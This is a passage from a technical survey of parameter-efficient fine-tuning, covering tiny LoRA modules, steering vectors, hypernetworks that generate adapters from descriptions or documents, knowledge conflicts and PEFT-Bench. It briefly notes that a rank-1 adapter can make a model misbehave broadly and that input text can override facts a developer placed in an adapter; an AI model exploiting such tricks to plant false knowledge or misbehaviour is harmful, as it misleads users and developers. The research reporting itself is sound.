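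Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. They suggest that supervised training has to fit every detail of the example solutions, relevant or not, while a reward indicates which features of a solution matter.

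A second experiment trained on harder problems and tested on six sets:

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | Average of six sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 54.6 |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 91.7 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters gave two thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%. In the same table, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Much of the headline 15-point gain in that experiment may therefore have come from handling the test's prompt and answer format.

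In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) applied a slightly simplified TinyLoRA to ten models from four families and replaced gradient descent with a guided search. A statistical model predicts which parameter values are promising, the language model tries one set on a batch of problems, and the result updates the prediction. With one to four parameters, the search matched or beat GRPO's gains using about 30% of the training computation. When it directly optimized the accuracy of the model's most likely answers, it overtook GRPO after an average of about 2,000 solutions, while GRPO used 101,000. Two thousand right-or-wrong results can't teach a model much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability that the search brought out.

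### Vectors that reproduce reinforcement learning

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, tested whether a method even simpler than a low-rank adapter could reproduce the effects of reinforcement learning. They trained a teacher model with reinforcement learning. Then they froze the original model, added one vector to the output of each selected layer, and trained the vectors so that the model imitated the teacher. Each vector is the same for every input and token. One vector in every layer of the example model would total 131,072 trained parameters.

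On most of the tasks, which covered mathematics, science, programming and instruction following, the vectors recovered over 85% of the teacher's gain. They did much worse with teachers trained in other ways. The further a teacher's behaviour was from the original model's, the more the vectors fell behind LoRA, and the more LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning. Matching a distant teacher seems to require different corrections for different inputs, which a constant vector can't make.

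Vectors also worked badly near the output, where few layers remain to turn a constant shift into different effects for different tokens. Letting the vector's strength depend on the token improved results there, while adding the same number of parameters without this dependence did not.

More than one set of vectors worked for the same task. On a set of science questions, Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors one after another, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first scored 67.5% on its own, and the eighth still scored 62.0%.

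Image models offer a cleaner test because it is easier to find something a model cannot draw. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn random noise into a picture in a series of steps. They trained vectors on frozen models to match the predictions of publicly available versions that reinforcement learning had improved at rendering text, placing objects or pleasing human judges. On one model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors had 0.29 million parameters in total, compared with 18.8 million for the LoRA module they were trained to match.

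The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain on six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% on two video models. They had to be trained, since averaging the difference in activations recovered only 12% of the gain for placing objects, compared with 96% for trained vectors. Vectors trained directly on the reward, with no improved model to imitate, slightly exceeded the original gains on both rewards tested.

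One constant shift can help a model write whatever words a user asks for, apparently because it makes the image follow the request more closely, while the request still supplies the words. In these models, the parts of the image get information about the request by attending to the text tokens. When Meral and colleagues restored the text tokens' original keys and values for this step, only 20.5% of the gain in text rendering remained. The improved model itself kept only 26.4%.

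The vectors were less effective at teaching a model to draw new subjects. Meral and colleagues compared them with LoRA modules that had learned six fictional people from example pictures. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the LoRA modules' gain in likeness, and a LoRA module with as many parameters as the vectors recovered more. After reinforcement learning, the same-size LoRA had shown no detectable advantage over the vectors on the image models.

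### Adapters that behave like a constant vector

Some ordinary LoRA modules do little more than add a vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a fine-tuned model draws conclusions not stated in its training examples. In one task, a model trained on the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities can then identify the real city and answer questions about it. In another, a model trained to take the risky option in a series of choices then describes itself as risk-seeking.

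Wang and colleagues trained a rank-64 module on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B, then recorded the vector it added at each of 40 token positions. Half the positions were in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the vectors lay along the same line. Using this direction as a steering vector reproduced some of the module's effect, but less reliably. Steering vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed LoRA on the city, risk and function-guessing tasks.

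For a model trained to be cautious, the words closest to the extracted vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The model evidently already had a concept of caution, and training needed only to activate it. Similarly, in the city task, the vector acts on the tokens of "City 12345" and connects the new name to a city the model already knows a lot about.

A constant vector can also produce behaviour that depends on the input. In one task, the model had to choose the risky option only when a trigger phrase was present. A vector added to the last token worked on new examples of the same kind, apparently by making that token attend to the trigger. But neither the vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report that it had a trigger.

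### Do small modules select abilities or teach them?

Many researchers conclude from results like these that small modules only bring out abilities the model already has. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed for GSM8K is already in the weights, and that training changes only the style, for example by making the model write longer solutions. Thirteen parameters fill 208 bits, as much as 26 letters of plain text, so they can't contain a method for solving word problems.

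In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) offer a way to test the claim for modules of any size. They consider the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the frozen model. Any prompt, training examples or adapter in the program count towards its length. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit.

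Without adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kB raised it to 78.4%. The shortest useful programs contained prompts, longer ones contained training examples, and only the longest contained adapters. This suggests that an adapter usually has far more parameters than it needs to hold the information it adds. But the smallest model kept improving until the program reached about 6 GB, roughly the size of the model itself. High scores may therefore require much more than selecting abilities the model already has, although there could be a shorter program that nobody has found.

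One objection is that the most striking results come from Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Thinking Machines used Llama for their main reinforcement learning tests because Qwen's pretraining data makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. In the TinyLoRA experiments, Llama needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance, and it barely improved with fewer than five parameters. All five models that Cai and colleagues used are Qwen models or build on one.

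*Spurious Rewards* (2025) reports that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of competition problems by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to help other model families. If random rewards can produce most of a gain, the gain is poor evidence that the model learned from the reward. This supports the idea of selection, but it also means that 13 parameters may be enough only for a model that pretraining has prepared unusually well.

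Kazakov and Javat found that Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B stayed below 4% with every adapter tested, on the same hard problems where Qwen3 8B reached 79%. They suspect the amount of pretraining explains the gap, since Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens and the other two on about 15 trillion, but the models also differ in many other ways. A model that almost never solves a problem gets almost no reward to learn from. Kazakov and Javat ran full fine-tuning only on Qwen3, so their results don't show whether training more parameters would have helped the other two.

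Selection can also bring out abilities that a model shows so rarely that a user would think it lacks them. Meral and colleagues looked at 146 prompts that an image model had failed on all three attempts. On a fourth attempt, it succeeded 14.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this rate by 64 percentage points, and the constant vectors recovered 97.7% of the increase.

The claim is too strong if it covers every small module. For example, Petrov and colleagues used a rank-1 LoRA module to teach a tiny transformer to count digits. Even the image vectors captured much of the likeness of people who don't exist, perhaps by combining features that the model could already draw. The evidence supports the narrower claim that modules of a few hundred numbers, and most modules trained by reinforcement learning, mainly make existing abilities more reliable. Supervised training of a larger adapter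 can teach a model new things, within the limits of the adapter's capacity and form.

### Facts, skills and style

Changing a model's style usually takes the fewest trained parameters. A few thousand can change its tone, its caution or the length of its answers, because its pretraining data already included text of many kinds. A rank-1 adapter is enough to make a model misbehave across a wide range of prompts.

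The most useful test for a skill is to sample the frozen model many times on representative problems. If some answers are correct, reinforcement learning can reward them, and a low-rank adapter is a reasonable first attempt. If none are correct, the developer needs either worked examples and an adapter large enough to learn from them, or a different model. A steering vector is a poor choice when the right correction differs between inputs.

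The number of parameters needed to store new facts grows in proportion to the number of facts. A catalogue of 10,000 products with 100 tokens of description each contains up to a million bits, which would need at least 500,000 parameters at 2 bits each. That is more than a hundred times the number in a single steering vector, but a rank-1 adapter on all of the example model's matrices has more than enough. Learning a new name for something the model already knows takes far fewer parameters, as the city task shows, because the model only has to learn the link between the name and the thing.

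## Generating an adapter from a task label, a description or a document

Storing a product catalogue in an adapter takes a training run, and every change to the catalogue takes another. A hypernetwork is trained once on many tasks or documents and can then generate an adapter for a new one in a single forward pass. In 2021 the input was usually a trained label for each task. By 2025 it could be a written description, and by 2026 a whole document.

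### From a task label

Karimi Mahabadi, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter-efficient Multi-task Fine-tuning for Transformers via Shared Hypernetworks*, generated bottleneck adapters for T5. They trained on eight tasks from GLUE, a suite of English tests that covers grammar, sentiment, paraphrase and logical inference. Their main design, HyperFormer++, produces an adapter in four steps:

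1. Look up three trained vectors of 64 numbers each: z for the task, l for the layer, and p for the adapter's position in the layer (after the attention block or after the feed-forward block).
2. Combine them into one vector of 64 numbers with a small two-layer network, I = h(z, l, p).
3. Multiply I by trained matrices to get the adapter's weights, (U, D) = (W_U I, W_D I). The scale γ and shift β of the adapter's normalisation step come from I in the same way.
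4. Insert the adapter, x ← x + LN(U GeLU(Dx)), where GeLU is a nonlinear function and LN normalises using γ and β.

Step 3 is linear, so every adapter's matrices are weighted sums of the same 64 templates, with the entries of I as the weights. Suppose there were only two templates, with first rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1). A task with I = (3, 1) would get the first row (3, 1, 5), and one with I = (1, 2) would get (1, 2, 0). Training on any task changes the templates for every task, but the tasks' separate vectors allow their adapters to differ.

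This also saves storage. With T tasks, L layers in each of T5's two stacks, width h and bottleneck width d, separate adapters have 4TL(2hd + 2h) parameters. The hypernetwork has about 2t(2hd + 2h), where t is 64, and this hardly changes with the number of tasks. The two counts are equal when T = t/(2L). The 222-million-parameter T5 has 12 layers per stack, so the hypernetwork is smaller when there are three or more tasks. For the eight GLUE tasks, it has about 5 million parameters, compared with 14.7 million for separate adapters.

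| Method (222-million-parameter T5) | Average GLUE score | Trained parameters per task, as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, one model per task | 84.67 | 100% |
| Adapters, trained separately | 84.88 | 0.87% |
| Full fine-tuning on all tasks together | 85.47 | 12.5% |
| Adapters trained together, shared normalisation | 85.83 | 0.82% |
| The same with much larger adapters | 85.84 | 12.73% |
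| HyperFormer, with a generator in every layer | 86.58 | 6.86% |
| HyperFormer++, with shared generators | 86.48 | 0.29% |

The lead of 1.6 points over separately trained adapters combines the effects of training on all tasks together, sharing the normalisation parameters and using a hypernetwork. The adapters with shared normalisation were also trained on all tasks together but without a hypernetwork, so comparing against them shows that the hypernetwork itself contributes 0.65 points. Extra parameters don't explain the gain, because the much larger adapters scored no better than the small ones.

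Even the 0.65-point lead depends on very few answers. The GLUE average combines 11 scores, and one inference dataset, RTE, accounts for 0.46 of the 0.65. Its test set here has about 138 questions, and HyperFormer++ got seven more of them right. A grammar dataset, CoLA, accounts for another 0.20, and the differences on the other nine scores cancel out. On a 60-million-parameter T5, the lead was 1.66 points and again came from these two datasets. Both have little training data, so sharing between tasks should help them most.

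A new task should in principle need only 64 new numbers, which make up its task vector. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had few examples, training only this vector did worse than training the hypernetwork as well, so they trained both. With 16 examples from PAWS, a paraphrase dataset, and a vector initialized from a similar GLUE task, accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 63.4% for adapters and 54.2% for full fine-tuning. With 16 examples from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, no method got above 57%.

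*HyperPrompt* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) used hypernetworks to generate prefixes, adding as little as 0.14% to the model's parameters. It also trained all of T5, because freezing T5 caused a large drop in SuperGLUE scores. At 11 billion parameters, the method scored 91.3 on SuperGLUE, compared with 90.2 for ordinary training on all tasks together, but this is only weak evidence of how well generated prefixes work with a frozen model.

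### From a written description

HyperFormer has to train on a task before it can use that task's label, so it can't generate an adapter for a task that has no examples. A hypernetwork that takes a task description instead of a label can generate an adapter without examples. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) generated bottleneck adapters this way, after fine-tuning the main model on all the training tasks. In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) kept the main model frozen and generated LoRA modules.

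In Text-to-LoRA, a separate pretrained model turns the description into a vector e. The hypernetwork H takes e and a trained vector for each layer l, and outputs that layer's two low-rank matrices:

(A_l, B_l) = H(e, l)

There are two ways to train H. Reconstruction training starts from a library of ordinary LoRA modules and makes H reproduce their weights from their descriptions. Supervised training needs no library. It inserts the generated module into the frozen model, computes the usual loss on the task's examples, and passes the gradient back through the module into H:

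minimise over H: −log p(y | x, model with H(e))

Reconstruction works well as compression. After training on nine LoRA modules, the hypernetwork produced copies that matched the originals on the corresponding test sets. Reconstruction handles new tasks less well than supervised training does. The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training* reports average scores on unseen benchmarks of 61.8% for reconstruction and 66.3% for supervised training, and that the researchers credit supervised training with grouping similar tasks more effectively.

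Part of the reason may be that a LoRA module's weights are not unique. For any invertible matrix M with r rows and columns,

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA

so two training runs on similar tasks can produce modules that do nearly the same thing with very different numbers. Reconstruction training then has to fit those arbitrary differences, while supervised training only has to get the outputs right.

Most of the hypernetwork's parameters are in its last layer, because it has to output so many numbers. In the example model, the matrix A for one query projection at rank 8 has 32,768 entries. A generator with a hidden width of 512 would need 16.8 million weights to output them all at once, but only 2.1 million to output one row of 4,096 at a time. Charakorn and colleagues built three versions that differ in how much they output at a time, with 55, 34 and 5 million parameters.

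The training set had 479 tasks with 128 examples each, and the frozen model was Mistral-7B-Instruct. *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the paper's results on ten benchmarks, and on the eight of them that also had conventional adapters for comparison:

| Adaptation of Mistral-7B-Instruct | Ten benchmarks | Eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None, plain prompt | 55.8% | 60.0% |
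| None, task description in the prompt | 60.6% | – |
| One LoRA module trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3% | 71.9% |
| Text-to-LoRA | 67.7% | 73.9% |
| LoRA module trained on the benchmark's own task | – | 75.8% |

Text-to-LoRA scored 11.9 points higher than the plain prompt on the ten benchmarks. A single shared module that never receives a description gained 10.5 points, much of which may come from general practice with short-answer tasks. The description adds the other 1.4 points. On the eight benchmarks, it closes about half of the gap between the shared module and separately trained ones, which is useful for a method that needs no examples from the new task.

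An adapter's performance depends on the description it is generated from. When Charakorn and colleagues gave the hypernetwork descriptions that didn't match the task, scores fell. In an example that The Decoder reproduces, the model solved a word problem about counting sheep when it used adapters generated from precise descriptions of mathematical reasoning, but got it wrong with one generated from a vague description. The wording therefore needs tuning, much as a prompt does, but a poor description is harder to debug because it produces a few million weights that nobody can read.

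HyperSteer, also from 2025, generates a steering vector instead of an adapter. Its inputs are a written steering instruction and the frozen model's activations, so it needs no new examples for each concept, unlike the trained vectors in AxBench. After training on thousands of instructions, it outperformed earlier steering methods, even on instructions it had not seen in training, and did about as well as prompting.

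### From a document

A document, unlike a task description, can contain hundreds of facts that the model has never encountered. The usual way to supply them is to put the document in the model's input, at a cost in memory and speed. An older alternative, context distillation, trains the model to answer without the document as it would with it. If c is the document, x a question and y an answer, it trains new weights θ_c to minimise

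KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θc(y | x) )

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This needs a set of questions about the document, and a training run for each document.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained one hypernetwork to replace all of those runs. The objective is the same except that θ_c becomes θ + H(c), and training averages it over millions of documents. The adapter for a document comes about as follows:

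1. Run the document through the frozen model and record the activations in every layer.
2. In each layer, let eight trained query vectors attend to the activations of all the document's tokens. However long the document is, the result is eight vectors.
3. Turn each of the eight vectors into one row of A and one column of B. This gives a rank-8 module for the last matrix of the layer's feed-forward block.
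4. If the document is too long, split it into chunks, generate a module for each chunk and join them.

Joining two modules means stacking their matrices, and the result is simply the sum of the two weight changes:

[B₁ B₂] [A₁; A₂] = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Ten chunks therefore give a rank-80 module, although the hypernetwork itself only ever outputs rank 8.

In the example model, one of these rank-8 modules would have 32 × 8 × (4,096 + 14,336) ≈ 4.7 million parameters. This is as many numbers as in the keys and values of 72 tokens, but the module can replace a chunk of 8,000 tokens.

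The frozen model was Google's Gemma-2-2B, and the hypernetwork had 309 million parameters. Its training set contained 3.2 million texts, mostly educational web pages. A larger Gemma model wrote ten questions about each web page, and Gemma-2-2B answered them with the page in its input. Training used Gemma-2-2B's word probabilities for these answers as targets, rather than just the words. When the team used half of the training and replaced these targets with ordinary next-word prediction, the score on SQuAD's reading questions fell from 82% to 76% of the model's score with the passage in its input.

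#### Recall beyond the context window

Doc-to-LoRA tests whether a model can recall a four-digit "magic number" given in one sentence of a long, otherwise irrelevant text. Gemma-2-2B has a context window of about 8,000 tokens, and its accuracy drops sharply beyond that. With an adapter generated from the text, and without the text in its input, its accuracy stayed close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens. The hypernetwork for this test had trained only on texts of up to 256 tokens. For a text of 128,000 tokens, answering with the adapter took less than 50 MB of extra memory, compared with over 12 GB when the text was in the input.

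This test is easier than recalling a document in general, because the question was the same in training and testing, so the hypernetwork could learn to find the magic number and ignore everything else. The test does show that modules generated from different chunks combine well, since the one with the answer still works when combined with 39 generated from irrelevant text.

#### Real documents

Results were mixed on ordinary questions about real documents. The table shows scores on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. A score of 100% means performing as well as the model does when its input includes the document, truncated to fit the context window.

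| Method | Relative score | Time per document | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 86% | 0.2 s | 11.5 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 84% | 0.6 s | 3.8 GB |
| Distillation with 5 generated questions | 70% | 73 s | 79 GB |
| Distillation with 25 generated questions | 75% | 465 s | 60 GB |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90% | 40 s | 7.8 GB |

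The last row is an upper limit, because nobody knows the user's question in advance. On two other sets of long documents, Doc-to-LoRA reached only 48% and 53%. Distillation with 25 questions did better on the first set, at 53%. On shorter passages, Doc-to-LoRA's relative scores were 91% on ROPES, which tests reasoning from background knowledge, and 81% on SQuAD, but 66% on DROP, where the questions often involve counting or arithmetic.

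The adapter's capacity is unlikely to be the limit. At the previous section's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, even the small modules for Gemma could hold millions of bits, far more than a few thousand tokens contain. Still, raising the rank from 8 to 16 improved SQuAD from 81% to 90%. Each extra rank adds another query vector that attends to the document, so the improvement may come from extracting more of the text rather than having more room to store it.

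Doc-to-LoRA did worse on long documents with Mistral-7B. Neither it nor distillation did much better than answering with no document, and Charakorn and colleagues have no explanation.

Doc-to-LoRA can also pass on information from images. When a model that processes images supplied the activations to the hypernetwork, the adapted text-only Gemma sorted photographs into ten categories with 75% accuracy, although the hypernetwork had been trained only on text.

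#### SHINE and larger models

SHINE, published in the same month as Doc-to-LoRA, has the same aim but a different generator. According to *Latent Merger* (2026), the frozen model produces "memory states" from the document, and a transformer then converts these into adapter weights. That transformer's structure mirrors the adapter's, so information can pass between layers before the weights are final. In Doc-to-LoRA, each layer's weights depend only on the activations from that layer.

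Doc-to-LoRA also needs a new hypernetwork for every frozen model. *Internalizer* (2026) shares most of its hypernetwork between models and trains only thin input and output layers for each. Its target, DeepSeek v4 Flash, has 284 billion parameters and is twenty times larger than any earlier target. For an unseen document of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model predicted 84.9% of the tokens correctly when given the true text before each one.

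The unadapted model would get about 63% right on this measure, since much of any text is predictable. The adapter therefore removed roughly three fifths of the errors. Predicting the next word is also easier than answering a question about the text. The hypernetwork has not yet been fine-tuned or tested on real tasks.

### Skills and feedback for agents

AI agents often use skills, which are written instructions for particular jobs that take up space in the agent's input at every step. *Parametric Skills* (2026) converts the text of a skill into a LoRA module. It starts with SHINE's general pretraining and adds three stages of training, the first of which makes the adapted model reproduce the text of the skill. The base model stays frozen in all three stages.

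*vSFT* (2026) generates adapters from feedback instead. A supervisor comments on what the agent did, a hypernetwork turns the comment into a weight update, and the agent tries again. When adapters are generated from text, a developer can store and edit the text and produce the weights only when needed.

An agent that uses several skills or documents at once needs a way to combine their adapters. Doc-to-LoRA joins them, so the module grows with each adapter added. *Latent Merger* combines the vectors inside the hypernetwork before they become weights, then generates a single adapter from the result.

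### When one hypernetwork is cheaper than many training runs

Training Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork took about five days on eight H200 chips, or 3.5 million chip-seconds. Dividing this by the time it saves per document gives the number of documents at which it pays for itself:

| Alternative | Time per document on one chip | Documents needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation with 25 generated questions | 465 s | about 7,400 |
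| Distillation with 5 generated questions | 73 s | about 48,000 |
| Distillation on a single known question | 40 s | about 86,000 |

These figures don't include writing and answering the questions for millions of training texts, so the real numbers are higher. They also don't account for differences in quality between the alternatives. On a sample of 100 SQuAD passages, distillation with 100 questions took over ten minutes per passage and reached a relative score of 65%, while Doc-to-LoRA reached 87%. Charakorn and colleagues say that distillation with hundreds or thousands of questions would probably overtake Doc-to-LoRA but would take even longer. A company with a few hundred stable documents could wait that long and has little reason to train a hypernetwork, but distillation would be too slow for a company whose documents change by the minute.

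Leaving the document in the input usually gives better answers and requires no training, so it is a stronger alternative to a generated adapter than distillation is. The hypernetwork also needs the frozen model to process the document once to produce the activations. After that, the adapter saves memory. For the example model, the keys and values of 8,000 tokens take about 1 GB at two bytes per number, while the rank-8 adapter takes 9 MB. An adapter is therefore most useful when a server must keep many documents ready, or when a document is too long for the context window.

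Whether to generate or train an adapter for a task depends on the available data. Text-to-LoRA needed about 61,000 examples from 479 tasks, and still scored 1.9 points below LoRA modules trained separately on each task. With examples for a dozen tasks, training a separate adapter for each takes fewer resources and works better. The hypernetwork makes sense when new tasks keep arriving without examples, provided they resemble the training tasks.

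### Inputs unlike the training set

The Decoder reports that Text-to-LoRA's performance depends on how similar a new task is to its training tasks, and that the system falls further behind conventional modules on complex tasks unlike those it was trained on. Training on more tasks improved its results on new ones. Trained networks usually behave this way, but the weakness is easier to overlook in a hypernetwork because it outputs a complete adapter for any description, including one it can't handle.

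Doc-to-LoRA has a similar problem with its training questions. They were all about the document, so training did not penalise an adapter for damaging other knowledge. Charakorn and colleagues tested this by generating an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asking SQuAD questions without their passages. The score was 0.096, compared with 0.201 for the original model with that sentence in its input. An adapter generated from an unrelated book chapter lowered the score from 0.175 to 0.126. Ordinary distillation caused no such drop.

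They suspect that the hypernetwork has learned to treat every question as being about the document, and they suggest adding unrelated questions to the training data. Until someone shows that this works, a server should load a document's adapter only for questions about that document.

### Facts that contradict the model

People often want to give a model a document because the model's knowledge is out of date. The adapter generated from that document then has to override an old fact as well as add a new one. *The Override Gap* (2026), by Cheng, Shi and Li, found that generated adapters can fail at this when their influence is weaker than that of the model's existing knowledge. Suppose the frozen model scores the old answer 4 points higher than the new one, and the adapter shifts the difference by 3. The model still gives the old answer, even though the adapter contains the right fact. Multiplying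 the adapter's effect by 1.5 would shift the difference by 4.5, and the model would give the new answer.

Cheng and colleagues therefore strengthened the adapter selectively, which improved the handling of conflicts. Strengthening it everywhere would be risky because an unrelated adapter can already do considerable damage to other answers.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning*, tested a three-way conflict using SHINE with Qwen3-8B as the frozen model. They collected 3,268 questions that Qwen3-8B answers correctly on its own. For each, another model wrote two different false answers. One went into the model's input as text, and the other went through the hypernetwork into an adapter. The results show which source decided the answer:

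| Source of the answer | Share of answers | Average confidence of the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the input | 57.10% | 0.842 |
| Generated adapter | 27.20% | 0.885 |
| Frozen model's own knowledge | 8.75% | 0.962 |
| None of the three | 6.95% | 0.894 |

Confidence here is the probability that the unadapted model gave to the first token of the correct answer. It was highest where the model kept its original answer, which agrees with *The Override Gap*. Most answers followed the competing text, so the 27.20% doesn't measure how often adapters override the model when there is no such text. Among answers that followed either the adapter or the unadapted model, about three in four followed the adapter.

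Some false statements might be more believable than others, so Zheng and colleagues swapped the statement in the text with the one in the adapter and ran the test again. The number of answers that followed the text barely changed, from 1,866 to 1,786. Of the answers that had followed the text, 71% followed the new text after the swap, and 22% stayed with the old statement, which was now in the adapter. How a statement reaches the model therefore matters more than what it says. The pattern was weaker for answers that had followed the adapter, of which 46% followed the adapter again and 40% stayed with the same statement.

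A model that follows the input text over its adapter is often convenient, because a user can correct an outdated adapter with a sentence. However, anyone who controls the input can usually override what a developer has put into the adapter.

A steering vector can change the preference. For each source, Zheng and colleagues averaged the shift that a conflicting fact caused in the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, keeping only the part at right angles to the original activation. On 100 new examples, adding the adapter's vector made the model favour the adapter's answer, and adding the text's vector made it favour the text's answer.

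#### Combining a generated fact with other knowledge

A model can fail to combine a fact from an adapter with one it learned earlier. Suppose an adapter contains the fact that a company's founder was born in Lyon, and a user asks in which country the founder was born. The model has to get "Lyon" from the adapter and "France" from its original weights. On 800 questions of this type, Zheng and colleagues found that the model stopped at the intermediate answer 97% of the time and gave the final one 0.25% of the time. When the adapter supplied the second fact instead of the first, the model answered correctly 3% of the time. It answered correctly 80% to 83% of the time when the new fact was in the input as text.

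For some combinations, accuracy overstated how well the model connected facts. It was 96% when the adapter supplied the first fact and the text supplied the second, but the model could answer a question about a place by picking the only place name in the text, without connecting the two facts. A stricter test added a second chain of facts with the same relations but different names, so that the model had to follow the right chain, and accuracy fell to less than 2%.

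These results come from one hypernetwork and one 8-billion-parameter model. Doc-to-LoRA's 86% on 2WikiMultihopQA suggests that combining facts from within a single document is easier than combining them with the model's own knowledge. When the model must do the latter, putting the facts in the input is safer. A developer who uses an adapter should test it with pairs of questions about the same relation but different names, with different answers.

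## Choosing a method, checking it and serving it

Few developers have a hypernetwork for their model, so most choose between writing a prompt, finding a steering vector and training a module. Five questions narrow the choice. Their order matters because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

### Five questions

The first question is whether a written prompt is enough. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for app developers adapting the language model on Apple's devices, recommends getting the most out of prompts and tool calling (letting the model use outside programs) before training anything. Training is worth considering when a good prompt still doesn't produce accurate or consistent enough results, or when it needs so many examples that it slows every request. Prompts also perform well compared with steering. On AxBench, only well-trained vectors have outperformed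 them, and only on some models.

The second question is how much access the developer has to the model. Training a soft prompt, a scaling vector or an adapter requires gradients from inside the model. Computing a steering vector requires only activations, but applying it requires a server that can change them on every request. A developer who can only send text to a company's model is limited to prompts and whatever fine-tuning the company sells.

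The next two questions, how many examples there are and whether the aim is a skill, a fact or a manner, are easier to answer together:

| Aim | Material available | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| A tone, caution or another manner | About 100 contrasting pairs | A steering vector, preferably trained |
| A skill the model sometimes shows | Problems with checkable answers | A low-rank LoRA module and reinforcement learning |
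| A skill the model never shows | Thousands of worked examples | LoRA on all matrices, with a rank that suits the amount of data |
| A simple classification task | A few dozen labelled examples | The examples in the prompt first, then LoRA or (IA)³ |
| Facts that fit in the input | The documents | No module |
| Many stable facts | Documents and questions about them | LoRA |
| New tasks that keep arriving | Only descriptions | Generated adapters, if the tasks resemble the hypernetwork's training tasks |

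Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) report in *From Weights to Activations* that 80 to 100 contrasting pairs are needed, with little improvement beyond that. For adapters, Apple suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. These are rough estimates, and a developer can check them by training on half of the data and then on all of it. If the score hardly changes, more examples of the same kind probably won't help.

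Finally, the choice depends on how many tasks must run at once. A developer can merge a LoRA module into the weights for a single task, so that it adds no computation during serving, but modules for many tasks have to stay separate. Soft prompts and scaling vectors are the smallest and simplest to batch, though most work on serving software has focused on LoRA.

### PEFT-Bench

Such recommendations draw on many experiments with different models and settings. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods under the same conditions, using Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has the example model's dimensions, and 27 datasets: 21 for language understanding and reasoning, three for mathematics and three for writing code.

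Three of the methods are new here. P-Tuning trains a soft prompt through a small recurrent network. LNTuning trains only the scale factors in the model's normalisation steps. BitFit trains constants added to the outputs of some matrices, in this case the query and value matrices.

To account for costs, Belanec and colleagues divide a method's average score P by three penalties:

adjusted score = P / [(1 + M_p / C_p) (1 + M_f / C_f) (1 + M_m / C_m)]

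M_p is the number of trained parameters, M_f is the number of extra operations when the model runs, and M_m is the memory used in training. The constants C_p, C_f and C_m, which set the scale, are 500 million parameters, 10 trillion operations and 94 GB. LoRA trains 14.7 million parameters, which multiplies its score by 0.97. Its memory use multiplies the score by 0.77, and its extra operations are negligible, so the score falls from 80.1 to about 60.

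| Method | Trained parameters | Reported average | Mean of the 27 published scores | Cost-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 14.7 million | 80.1 | 77.9 | 60.08 |
| LNTuning | 266,240 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 60.19 |
| BitFit | 163,840 | 75.3 | 74.9 | 60.10 |
| (IA)³ | 196,608 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 55.62 |
| P-Tuning | 53.1 million | 51.7 | 54.7 | 29.26 |
| Prompt tuning, 100 vectors | 409,600 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 29.49 |
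| Prefix tuning, 32 positions | 34.2 million | 45.9 | 41.9 | 33.18 |
| No training | 0 | – | 56.6 | – |

LoRA had the best average, (IA)³ came a few points behind, and all three prompt-based methods did worse than no training. The penalty-adjusted score doesn't reliably rank the top three methods. LNTuning leads by 0.09 points, but the reported averages differ from the means of the published dataset scores by up to 4 points, perhaps because they come from different runs. Using those means would put BitFit first. The winner also depends on how the penalties are weighted. LoRA leads if the weight on trained parameters is reduced, and BitFit leads if all three weights are doubled.

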